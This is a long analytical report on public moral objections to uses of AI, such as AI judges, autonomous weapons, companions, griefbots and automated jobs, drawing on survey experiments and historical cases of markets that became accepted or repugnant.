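Baron came to a similar view in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), written with Sarah Leshner. They found that people were often willing to compromise a protected value when the harm to it was small or unlikely. Asking people to think of counterexamples also weakened their claims that the value was absolute.

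The share of people who pass the test is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share who would never trade, including in surveys that have used the test on AI. It may still be a good predictor of political opposition, because someone who says "never" can write to a senator today even if an enormous benefit would later change their mind.

### Switching points for AI judges and weapons

A better test would replace "no matter how great the benefits" with actual numbers. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, preregistered such an experiment in May 2026. They planned to question 1,500 American adults in the second half of that month, with 375 in each of four groups. Each participant would consider either AI judges or autonomous weapons, and the system would be either fully autonomous or overseen by a person who authorises each decision or can override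 it.

Participants first choose between the existing human system and the AI system with no stated difference in results. They then choose again with the AI system's results described as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent better. Anyone who still rejects it at 30 percent is offered improvements of 40, 50, 75 and 100 percent. A participant's switching point is the smallest improvement they accept, and Chan and Kurtis call anyone who rejects every offer a never-switcher.

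Participants go through this sequence for three kinds of benefit. The first is performance, meaning public safety for the judges and military success for the weapons. The second is equal treatment of different groups by the judges, or protection of civilians by the weapons. The third is lower cost. Participants also answer questions about how much worse one of these results could get in return for a given improvement in another.

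Switching points distinguish between people whom an ordinary poll would group together. Two participants might both reject an AI judge that is as good as a human one, but one would accept it after a 5 percent improvement and the other only after a 75 percent improvement. Comparing the three benefits also tests the theory of taboo trade-offs. If many people refuse to switch for any cost saving but do switch for fairer verdicts or fewer dead civilians, they object to trading justice or lives for money. People who refuse every improvement in all three benefits come closest to holding a protected value, though even they might accept an improvement larger than 100 percent.

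To get evidence that doesn't depend on hypothetical answers, Chan and Kurtis also set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in the participant's assigned field, such as Stop Killer Robots for weapons or the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law for judges. Participants can decide what happens to the donation or let a computer decide at random. Those who decide themselves receive a 75-cent bonus if they leave it at $100, 50 cents if they raise or lower it by $50, and nothing if they double or cancel it. An opponent of AI who doubles the donation therefore gives up 75 cents.

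The sacrifice is very small because the researchers will carry out only one randomly selected participant's choice. With 1,500 participants, doubling the donation costs each one a twentieth of a cent on average. The task can show which side people are on, but it gives little evidence of how much they would give up for it. In the judges groups, it may also measure general support for civil rights, since a participant could like the Lawyers' Committee without having any view on AI judges.

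The public registration, last revised on 18 May, contains the design but no results. The survey was due to end on 29 May.

The results, whatever they are, will apply only loosely to consumer products, because neither AI judges nor autonomous weapons involve a repugnant transaction between willing parties. A defendant does not choose an AI judge, and nobody agrees to be an autonomous weapon's target. A person who would never accept an AI judge might not object to a neighbour's AI companion.

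### What opponents of autonomous weapons believe about errors

Experiments on autonomous weapons show that many opponents respond to benefits. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force about to attack a suspected insurgent camp in Nigeria. Its commander could send a drone flown by a human pilot or one whose software would choose the target. When participants had no information about errors, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone.

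Other groups learned how often each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. When the risk was equal, the odds of preferring the autonomous drone were twice as high as with no information. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make the mistake, the odds were ten times as high as at equal risk. These ratios imply that support rose from 7 percent to roughly 13 percent and then to about 60 percent. A much larger safety advantage added little support, and about a third of participants would still have chosen the human pilot.

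Much of the opposition behind the low starting figure came from a belief that the autonomous drone would make more errors. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. But participants who thought the two risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone. Concern about accountability did not explain much of this remaining preference, since telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

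The pattern seems to hold outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks, although overall support for using autonomous weapons was higher in China.

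These results do not refute the theory of taboo trade-offs. Choosing a drone that kills fewer civilians means giving up human control to save lives. This is closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one, so the theory predicts that people will be more willing to make it. Cheaper drones would be a harder test, so the cost questions in Chan and Kurtis's design matter.

Some resistance seems to be to the weapon itself. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) varied the type of weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the effectiveness of military strikes in an American survey experiment. Casualties had the largest effect on support, but people still favoured some types of weapon over others when the other details changed.

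For AI, this resistance appears to be fairly narrow. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Autonomous destruction of enemy units was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept this use, but no less supportive of the six uses overall. Believing that AI benefits society predicted support much more strongly than this objection predicted opposition, even for the autonomous weapon. The survey measured associations, so it cannot show that persuading people of AI's benefits would change their view of the weapon.

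Some people who object to a product on moral grounds will still accept trade-offs. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) classify attitudes to autonomous weapons by whether a person holds a moral conviction and, separately, whether the person is concerned with the weapon's inherent nature or its results. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Someone who opposes these weapons because killing civilians is wrong has a moral conviction that a more accurate weapon could satisfy. A parent who opposes an AI babysitter because nobody should put a child at risk may likewise accept one with a good enough safety record, while a parent who thinks only people should raise children will not.

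## What surveys find about moral objections to uses of AI

Governments would choose whether to use AI judges and autonomous weapons, but three American studies cover uses closer to ordinary life, including childcare, therapy, romance and simulations of the dead. Friis and Riley asked which jobs people would hand over to AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* examines whether people who object to one use also object to others. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked about a hundred uses and looked for the qualities that make some less acceptable than others.

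### Jobs people want kept human

Friis and Riley's *Performance or Principle* (October 2025) surveyed 2,357 people who matched American adults in age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each respondent read the official titles and descriptions of ten occupations chosen at random from 940. For each occupation, they said whether current AI should help workers with the core tasks and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered both questions again for a better and much cheaper AI.

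According to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the survey, 94 percent favoured using today's AI to help human workers, and almost 96 percent favoured using the better version.

Full automation was less popular. A majority supported it in 30 percent of occupations with today's AI and in 58 percent with the better, cheaper AI. According to the paper's abstract, which Roth reproduces, resistance in most occupations comes from concerns about performance. The figures support a more modest conclusion, because the better AI gained a majority in only two fifths of the occupations that lacked one at first (28 of every 70), assuming no occupation lost its majority. In the other three fifths, it may have raised support without bringing it to half.

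Friis and Riley wrote a scale of seven statements to identify objections based on principle. Two of the statements appear in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar presentation by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026). One is that machines should never do the job, "no matter how advanced AI becomes", and the other is that the respondent would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing it. A respondent's repugnance score is the average of their answers, from 1 to 7. The table gives some of the highest and lowest scores for occupations.

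| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The two statements measure slightly different things. Someone who would feel betrayed on discovering that their therapist was an AI might not object if the clinic had told them at the start. A disclosure rule could therefore resolve that objection, but not the objection of someone who believes machines should never provide therapy.

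Friis and Riley class the automation of an occupation as morally repugnant if the 95 percent confidence interval around its average score lies entirely above 4, the midpoint of the scale. About 12 percent of occupations met this standard, including funeral directors and artists. The figure depends partly on the size of the survey. The survey collected 23,570 ratings for 940 occupations, or only about 25 per occupation. If the ratings for an occupation had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, for example, their average would have to be roughly 4.7 or higher for it to count as repugnant. A larger survey would give narrower intervals, so more occupations would probably be classed as repugnant, and more as permissible, even if people's opinions were the same.

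It is also unclear what respondents imagined when told to suppose that an AI outperformed the clergy. Someone who believes that a priest has to be human cannot picture a better artificial one. That person will object however much the technology improves, but because of a view of what the job consists of, which need not involve any horror of machines. Childcare raises the same difficulty if part of the job is being fond of the child. The survey also included only one improvement, of unstated size, whereas Chan and Kurtis planned to use numbered steps.

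About 30 percent of jobs fall between those that people would give to a better AI and those they call off-limits. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* gives bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators as examples of jobs that people were reluctant to automate even with better technology. James Riley suggests that customers sometimes care how a thing was made as well as what it cost. Sympathy for workers would produce the same answers, because respondents were judging the replacement of a whole occupation, and a better and cheaper AI makes unemployment more likely. Some of the opposition that remains when the AI improves may therefore be opposition to job losses. That would matter much more for AI caregivers, which may replace nurses and nannies, than for AI companions, since few people are paid to provide friendship.

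The occupations where people resisted AI also tend to pay more, and they employ disproportionate numbers of White people and women. A well-paid profession that the public already wants to protect is well placed to lobby for a law, so when such a law passes, it is harder to tell whether it resulted from public repugnance or organised interests.

Friis and Riley use the term "moral friction zones" for occupations that AI is capable of doing but people don't want it to do. The Harvard Business School AI Institute gives school psychologists and fraud examiners as examples. In "latent zones", such as cashiers and conveyor operators, people would accept more automation than AI can yet deliver. This distinction is useful for forecasting because a repugnance score gives little indication of when a conflict will start. People have no need to campaign against artificial athletes while the technology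 doesn't work, but chatbots that can hold a counselling session are already on sale.

Occupations may be too broad a unit for this kind of prediction. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals and found that they accepted AI for some tasks within a job but not others. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A therapist's job includes both listening to a patient and writing up the notes, and a score of 5.64 for the whole occupation does not show whether people would object to an AI writing the notes.

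### One general attitude to AI

Average scores for occupations do not show whether the same people object each time. A person might oppose AI clergy on religious grounds but welcome AI art, or might dislike both because they dislike AI. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a doctoral student in psychology, investigated this with colleagues including Yoel Inbar, who also worked on the survey of absolute opposition to genetically modified food.

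*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 69,890 American headlines from 2018 to 2024 and finds that AI attracted slightly more moral language than genetically modified food and vaccines. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. However, headlines reflect what journalists think is worth printing, and both older technologies stayed in wide use while people argued about them.

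The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. A minority opposed each one, ranging from 6 to 44 percent depending on the application. Michael Inzlicht, who supervises Oldemburgo de Mello and worked on the study, wrote the introduction to her later essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026). He also describes the people who moralize AI as "a minority despite how loud they are".

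Most opponents of an application met the test for consequence insensitivity, meaning that they disregarded its risks and benefits. They also tended to think that using a little of such AI was as bad as using a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere, regardless of local customs. An early abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents were insensitive to consequences for AI art, companionship and legal tools, but not for the fourth application. If more than half of the opponents of the least popular application were insensitive to consequences, that group made up between 22 and 44 percent of the public.

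People who took a moral view of one application tended to take it of the others. The researchers fitted structural equation models, a relative of factor analysis, and found that a single hidden variable explained the answers best. A simple version of such a model is

sᵢⱼ = mⱼ + λⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is how strongly person i moralizes application j, and mⱼ is the average for that application. The person's general attitude to AI is fᵢ, and λⱼ is the weight of this attitude for the application. The last term, eᵢⱼ, covers everything else.

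Even if a single factor underlies attitudes to AI, a company selling AI companions may face a different level of opposition from one selling legal software. A single factor means that one value of f is enough for each person, but the averages, m, can still differ by any amount because correlations do not depend on averages. Suppose that people's general attitudes follow a bell curve and that a person opposes an application when their hostility to AI passes some cut-off. The cut-off would be about 1.55 standard deviations above the mean for an application that 6 percent oppose, and 0.15 for one that 44 percent oppose. The same general attitude could therefore produce both figures, even though the second application has about seven times as many opponents.

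The factor therefore helps predict who will object, but not which product they will object to most. It does imply that people who object to one product tend to object to others. If a scandal over AI art makes people more hostile to AI in general, makers of AI companions will suffer too. And if a company removes the romantic features from its companion, its firmest critics might still object, since their objection never depended on those features. However, the factor is based on only four applications, none of which involves looking after a child or imitating the dead. A survey that included those uses might well reveal a second factor.

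People who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. The researchers take this to mean that the moral feeling comes first and the reasons later. That may be right, but it is hard to tell from what people write. Someone who mentions water use, then errors, then lost jobs might be rationalising, or might have three separate worries. People's stated reasons for opposing kidney sales were just as hard to interpret.

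The researchers gave some participants a task in which using AI would help them, 75 days and 573 days after the surveys. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that each standard deviation of earlier moralization went with 42 percent less use of AI. The attitude therefore predicted behaviour more than a year later, even when acting on it put participants at a disadvantage. People who dislike AI on moral grounds may also dislike it for other reasons, so moral conviction may not account for the whole difference. The task also measured only participants' own use of AI, not whether they would try to stop others from using it.

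### Five qualities of an unacceptable use

Eriksson and colleagues studied differences between products. They wrote descriptions of 100 uses of AI: 40 in personal life, 40 by organisations, and 20 about how people treat AI systems, such as thanking one or lying to one. The final sample of 589 people matched the American population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant judged 12 uses, so each use received about 70 ratings.

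For each use, participants ticked whichever of five descriptions applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. The researchers had chosen these five from twelve candidates because they predicted best in a pilot survey. Participants then rated how acceptable the use was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated lowest, at 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant was rated highest, at 6.01.

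The researchers averaged the answers for each use and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts acceptability by adding up the five qualities with a weight on each. Each quality is the share of participants who ticked it, from 0 to 1. For the treatment of AI systems, the formula is

acceptability = 6.44 − 2.01 × risk + 0.26 × benefit − 2.73 × dishonesty − 2.74 × unnaturalness − 0.81 × reduced accountability

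No respondents thought that thanking an AI assistant was risky, and 60 percent thought it was beneficial. One percent thought it was dishonest, 19 percent thought it was unnatural, and 1 percent thought it threatened accountability. The predicted value is therefore 6.44 − 0 + 0.16 − 0.03 − 0.52 − 0.01 = 6.04, and the observed value is 6.01.

To test whether their formula would hold for new uses, the researchers predicted the acceptability of each of the 100 uses from a version fitted to the other 99. These predictions accounted for 91.4 percent of the variation in acceptability between uses. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 percent.

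Surveys suggest that moral objections to uses of AI go beyond costs and benefits. For *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (2025), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked people in Germany about 71 scenarios, most of which described what AI might be able to do. Perceived risk and benefit explained nearly all the variation in how people valued the scenarios, with benefit counting for more. Eriksson and colleagues asked instead about things people might do with AI, and found that dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability explained about 22 percentage points more of the variation than costs and benefits alone. Not all of that increase reflects repugnance, since honest labels could address much of the dishonesty and a liability rule could address the lack of accountability. Unnaturalness is the closest of the three to repugnance, but participants rarely found a use both unnatural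 and beneficial (the correlation was −0.62), so the analysis cannot determine exactly how much of the variation each explains.

### The regression applied to romance, care and the dead

The weights differ for personal uses:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

Benefit has by far the largest weight for personal uses. For organisational uses, benefit was not statistically significant but reduced accountability was, though it hardly matters for personal uses. A personal use that nobody described in any of the five ways would score 3.90, just under neutral, so it would need some visible benefit to become acceptable.

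For a romantic relationship with an AI by voice or text, the formula gives 3.90 − 0.48 + 0.63 − 0.22 − 1.45 − 0.02 = 2.36. Participants' average rating was 2.11. The table repeats the calculation for the other uses closest to the four products. Its first five columns give the percentage of participants who ticked each quality.

| Use | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability | Predicted | Observed |
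|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with an AI robot | 42 | 11 | 26 | 97 | 12 | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| Sex with an AI robot | 33 | 23 | 23 | 94 | 19 | 2.40 | 1.99 |
| Romance with an AI by voice or text | 46 | 23 | 19 | 91 | 14 | 2.36 | 2.11 |
| An AI version of oneself for others to talk to after one's death | 30 | 20 | 30 | 92 | 3 | 2.32 | 2.42 |
| A robot that looks after children | 86 | 15 | 11 | 78 | 47 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
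| A robot that looks after an elderly parent | 68 | 43 | 14 | 55 | 43 | 3.28 | 2.82 |
| An AI psychologist as one's main mental health support | 81 | 35 | 4 | 42 | 31 | 3.26 | 3.14 |
| Emotional support from AI in a personal crisis | 37 | 62 | 4 | 58 | 20 | 4.21 | 4.25 |

The predictions should be close because these uses helped determine the weights. The two largest errors, for sex robots and robot care of a parent, are both overestimates. This could mean that people object to something about these uses that the five qualities don't cover. With only about 70 ratings for each use, chance could also explain errors of this size.

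Romance with a robot and robot childcare have the same average rating, 1.89, for different reasons. Nearly everyone found the romance unnatural, but fewer than half found it risky. Risk was the most common complaint about childcare. The remedies should differ, as Hertwig argued about older markets, but greater safety alone would not make either product acceptable. If perceived risk fell to zero, the rating predicted by the formula would rise from 1.99 to 2.89 for the childcare robot and from 1.91 to 2.34 for the romance.

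The list does not include an AI friend. The closest items are emotional support in a crisis, which people on average found slightly acceptable, and romance by voice or text, which they did not. Perceived benefit accounts for more than half of the predicted gap in acceptability, since 62 percent saw some good in the emotional support and only 23 percent in the romance. Perceived unnaturalness accounts for less than a third. People might therefore object much less to an AI companion they see as a comfort to the lonely than to the same software sold as a girlfriend.

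The griefbot item is unusual because the person being imitated creates the imitation before dying, so their consent is not in question. The item still scored only 2.42. A consent rule may be a good idea for other reasons, but it would not by itself make griefbots acceptable to most people.

How a question describes the work also seems to matter. Clergy had the highest repugnance score in the Friis and Riley table, yet relying on AI for spiritual guidance scored 3.03 for acceptability in the other survey, well above childcare and romance. Similarly, people objected to AI therapists but not to emotional support from AI. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different scales and different people, but it suggests that people object more to abolishing a profession than to consulting a chatbot about the same problems.

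A redesign that changed several perceptions at once would do better than one that only reduced risk. If people came to see text-based romance as free of risk and deceit, and as beneficial as emotional support, but still as unnatural as they do now, the formula would give 4.12, just on the acceptable side of the neutral point of 4. But the formula adds the qualities together, so enough benefit always makes up for any amount of unnaturalness, and people with a protected value refuse to make that exchange. An average can also fail to show that such people exist, since it could still pass 4 if a quarter of the public would never accept AI romance and everyone else became relaxed about it.

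### Do the qualities explain the judgment?

The calculation also assumes that people notice a use's qualities before they judge it, but they may do the reverse. A participant who finds AI romance revolting may leave "creates benefit" unticked because ticking it would feel like an endorsement. The formula would then predict disapproval from other signs of disapproval, gathered from the same people a few minutes earlier.

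Eriksson and colleagues checked whether participants' judgments of a use's qualities were by-products of their verdict on it. They compared the qualities ticked by participants who found each use acceptable with those ticked by participants who did not. The two groups largely agreed on which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69 across the uses) and agreed fairly well on which were dishonest or unnatural, but they hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). Benefit, the quality with the greatest weight in personal life, therefore looks most like a by-product of the verdict, and the claim that people would accept AI romance if they saw its benefits may be circular.

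The researchers then recalculated each use's scores on the five qualities, giving supporters and opponents equal weight so that a use wouldn't look riskier just because it had more opponents. With the corrected scores, the five qualities accounted for 46.6 percent of the variation in acceptability, about half the original figure.

The correction may go too far. Very few participants approved of letting AI launch nuclear weapons, yet their answers count for half of the corrected measure. This makes the measure erratic, so some of the lost accuracy is probably noise. Still, 46.6 percent is the safer figure for forecasting reactions from a product's features, and 91.4 percent mainly shows how consistent people's answers are with each other.

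Both percentages refer to averages. When Eriksson and colleagues looked at individual ratings, differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7 percent of the variation, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance. Much of the variation could therefore reflect a general attitude to AI of the sort that *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes, although there are also real differences between products.

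The study also found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it, though this could be because people who approve of AI are more likely to try it.

### From "unacceptable" to "stop it"

None of these surveys asked directly whether the law should stop adults from using a product, and the wording of the question seems to make a large difference. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, AI romance by voice or text had an average rating of 2.11. With an average that low, at most 37 percent of respondents could have rated it 4 or higher, even if everyone else gave it the lowest rating, so at least 63 percent found it unacceptable. Yet in the surveys by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, which included romantic companions, no application was opposed by more than 44 percent of respondents. The samples and descriptions differed, but one plausible reason for the gap is that many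 people who find something unacceptable don't oppose others doing it.

*Why (not) use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that people make this distinction. The study asked 197 people whether each of ten uses of AI should be developed and whether they would use it themselves. Five of the uses replaced a worker and five gave health advice. About 63 percent thought an AI telemarketer should be developed, but only 46 percent would use its service. For an AI lawyer, slightly more people would use it (56 percent) than thought it should be developed (52 percent). An AI elementary school teacher was the least popular of the occupations, and only 38 percent thought it should be developed.

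Participants also explained each answer in their own words and said what would change it. Mun and colleagues used a language model, checked against human readers, to sort the explanations into those that weighed benefits against drawbacks and those that appealed to a rule, such as that it is wrong for a machine to do the work. Participants who gave rule-based reasons were more likely to reject the use of AI. Some considered empathy essential to being human and thought AI lacked it. These answers are a useful check on surveys that asked people to respond to statements beginning "no matter how", because these participants were not shown such a statement. They may still have made up their minds first and chosen a principle afterward.

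Disapproval is an unreliable guide to what governments allow. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, a car driving with no human on board scored 3.43, on the unacceptable side of neutral, and 94 percent of participants called it risky. Driverless taxis nevertheless carry paying passengers in several American cities. Illinois and Nevada have restricted AI therapy but still allow adults to use AI for romance, although an AI psychologist scored a full point higher than AI romance. Participants called the psychologist risky far more often, at 81 percent against 46, so the laws fit fear of harm better than they fit repugnance. AI therapy, unlike AI romance, also competes with a licensed profession that has an interest in protecting its licences.

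Most of this evidence is also American. The German scenarios suggest that people elsewhere weigh risks and benefits similarly, but they don't show how much unnaturalness matters outside the United States. AI romance and griefbots did worst on unnaturalness, so a company launching either in Berlin or Tokyo would have to guess how strong the most important objection would be there.

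## How repugnance fades or hardens over time

Nearly all the AI surveys described so far recorded opinion only once. A similar survey about moneylending in medieval Florence, or about slavery in colonial Virginia, would have been a poor guide to what later generations allowed. Roth's 2007 list of contested markets included some that had become respectable and others that had become crimes, and he noted that "the arrow of time points in both directions".

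### Reversals in both directions

Charging interest on loans took many centuries to become respectable. Aristotle called it contrary to nature because it made money breed money, Dante put usurers in the seventh circle of hell, and Luther urged Christians to behead them. Allen, Berg and Davidson (2022) use the case in *Repugnant innovation* to show how slowly moral norms can change. They write that governments outside the Islamic world now justify controls on interest almost entirely as protection against exploitation or financial instability. Leuker and colleagues' British respondents felt little moral outrage about charging interest. In this report's terms, protective rules such as rate caps replaced a ban on adult use.

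Slavery, by contrast, became more repugnant. Americans bought and sold people openly until the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865. Courts have read the same amendment as forbidding indentured servitude, even when a person enters it willingly. Indentured servants signed away years of labour, often in return for passage across the Atlantic, and this was once a common way for Europeans to reach America. Colonial courts could also sentence an insolvent debtor to servitude, but as servitude became more repugnant and debt less so, legislators made bankruptcy law gentler on debtors.

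Laws can change as quickly as opinions. The United States banned the sale of alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. A forecaster in 1925 who took the ban as proof of a settled national norm would have been wrong within a decade.

### Visible benefits

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, seems to have won acceptance much faster. According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, a majority of Americans in a 1969 Harris poll believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". In the 1970s the government suspended federal funding for IVF research, and Congress considered outlawing it. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy on 25 July 1978, and Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults less than two weeks later. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* reports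 that 60 percent favoured the procedure and 28 percent opposed it, while 53 percent said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child.

The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. Somebody can think a practice is against God's will without wanting to stop it. Gallup also supplied the reasons in its question, asking people whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would help infertile couples. In *Happy Birthday Louise*, the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, says the world greeted the birth with wonder and hope, and complains that some people are rewriting this history. The swing may therefore have been smaller than it looks.

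The birth answered one objection, because doctors had been debating whether IVF could produce a normal baby at all. Opinion then moved more slowly. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*.

Genetically modified food had no such moment. Most of Scott and colleagues' American respondents still opposed it after it had been on sale for about two decades, possibly because its benefits went mostly to farmers and shoppers could not see them. AI companions may have the same problem. If a lonely man feels better after a year of conversations with one, hardly anybody else will notice, whereas a user who comes to harm may be on the news.

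### New framing

Life insurance was legal in the early nineteenth-century United States, and prominent clergymen endorsed it, but it carried a stigma and few people bought it. Critics said it turned death into a commercial transaction. Wives were among its main opponents, although it was supposed to protect them. Some feared that a policy would tempt fate, and many regarded the payout as "blood money".

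The sociologist Viviana Zelizer wrote the standard account of how life insurance became acceptable. Her article *Human Values and the Market* describes an initial sense of profanation that faded by the later part of the nineteenth century. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* summarises the book that followed. From the 1830s, insurers largely stopped talking about finances and talked instead about piety and a father's duty. Because the man who paid the premiums would never collect, they could call their product the "pure, ripe fruit of absolute unselfishness", and they called men who refused to buy it selfish. They also hired agents to persuade people in person.

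The historian Sharon Ann Murphy explains the growth differently. An 1840 New York law, which other states copied, let a wife insure her husband's life and protect the payout from his creditors. In the same decade, entrepreneurs founded mutual companies, which share their profits with policyholders. Mutuals started with little capital, so they had to sell many policies and advertised aggressively. The table gives Murphy's figures for the total death benefit payable on all American policies and the average yearly growth they imply.

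| Year | Insurance in force | Yearly growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1830 | $0.6 million | |
| 1840 | just under $5 million | 24% |
| 1845 | $14.5 million | 24% |
| 1850 | just under $100 million | 47% |
| 1862 | almost $200 million | 6% |
| 1865 | just under $600 million | 44% |

Growth was no faster in the five years after the New York law than in the ten years before it. It sped up after 1845, when the mutuals were spreading, and then nearly stopped. Murphy attributes much of that pause to New York laws of 1849 and 1851 that required insurers to put up $100,000. A capital requirement is unlikely to have changed moral feeling, so business conditions must explain a good part of the pattern. The two accounts also differ on what the agents said. Commonplace's *Rest Assured*, a review of Murphy's book, stresses that the mutuals outpaced their rivals by selling insurance as an investment,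 which is close to the financial pitch that Zelizer thought insurers had dropped.

Insurers clearly gave their product a new moral meaning, but the sales figures can't show how much difference that made. Similarly, rapidly growing subscriptions to AI companions might mean that disapproval is fading, or only that the product is cheaper and better advertised.

In Marginal Revolution's *Repugnant Economics*, the economist Alex Tabarrok gives the older example of acting, which people found repugnant for more than two thousand years. Roman actors could not vote, hold office or give a trusted oath in court. Tabarrok thinks acting became respectable when people stopped seeing it as renting out one's body and began to see it as a skill that takes intelligence and training. He concludes that evidence of benefits will not shift such a norm unless somebody also reframes the activity.

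Reframing can also happen by accident, and it can deepen repugnance. In 1824 British law let anatomists dissect only the bodies of executed murderers. *The Lancet* complained that this rule sustained the public's prejudice against dissection by associating it with disgrace. The Anatomy Act of 1832 widened the legal supply of bodies, and attitudes changed slowly but profoundly over the following generations.

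### Redesign

Redesigning a transaction can make it less repugnant. Roth's own example is kidney exchange, which leaves out the money. Surrogacy is another example. Roth notes that people widely object to paying a birth mother for a child who is genetically hers, and the United States and the Hague Convention forbid such payments in international adoptions. Yet a largely unregulated American market grew up for surrogates who carry genetically unrelated embryos. Payment seemed less like buying a baby when the child wasn't genetically the surrogate's.

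A redesign can succeed without weakening the original objection. Congress approved kidney exchange but kept the ban on payment, so exchange avoided the repugnance toward buying kidneys and left it in place. Similarly, a company that removes romance from its AI companion might keep selling it without making AI romance any more acceptable.

### Entrepreneurs who move before the norm

Some companies start selling a product while most people still disapprove of it. Allen and colleagues call this repugnant innovation, and online gambling is one of their main cases. The first online casino, InterCasino, opened in the mid-1990s in Antigua, out of reach of the countries that restricted betting. Gambling dens had traditionally offered drink and prostitution along with cards. Online casinos mostly separated gambling from both, which removed one of the usual grounds for condemning it. They also created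 new grounds, such as sites that accept deposits and never pay out.

Allen and colleagues use the five dimensions from Leuker's survey to predict how fast an objection will fade. Unknown risk can shrink quickly as people trade and learn what happens. Moral outrage and the feeling that a thing should have no price depend on custom and religion, so overcoming them may take decades or centuries. The theory rests on a few case histories, and Allen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has historical ratings of the five dimensions. They also cite surrogacy, where entrepreneurs shifted a deep norm quickly.

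AI companions already have millions of users, so their makers have customers who would lose something under a ban. It also means that any early scandal will involve real people, at a time when most of the public has no experience with AI companions to weigh against the news.

### Information and organ payments

Historical cases involve several changes at once, but an experiment can isolate one. In *Sacred Values?* (2015), Elias, Lacetera and Macis gave some of their 3,417 American respondents a text about the organ shortage and how paying donors could reduce it. Support for payments was 52 percent among those who had not read the text and 72 percent among those who had. Similar texts about indoor prostitution and voluntary slavery contracts produced no overall change.

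Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015), in *Markets and Morals*, tested whether arguments for one market carry over to another. In late 2014 they recruited 5,324 Americans online and randomly assigned them to read one of three texts of about 500 words, or none. The texts covered the organ shortage, why economists think markets work well in general, and the falls in sexual violence and disease after an American state legalised indoor prostitution.

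To discourage respectable but insincere answers, the researchers asked respondents only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. Some respondents saw four harmless statements, and others saw the same four plus one in favour of legal payments for organs, or of legal prostitution. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agreed with the extra statement. Among respondents given no text to read, this was 67.6 percent for organ payments and 65.3 percent for prostitution.

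| Text | Change in support for organ payments | Change in support for legal prostitution |
|---|---|---|
| Markets in general | −10 points | −4 points |
| Organ shortage | not tested | +7 points |
| Benefits of legal prostitution | −20 points | not tested |

Only the 20-point fall was statistically significant. Most of it came from women, whose support dropped from 69 to 37 percent. The counting method gives imprecise estimates, so the size of that drop is uncertain. But the drop is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which women and religious respondents became less favourable to legal prostitution after reading about its benefits.

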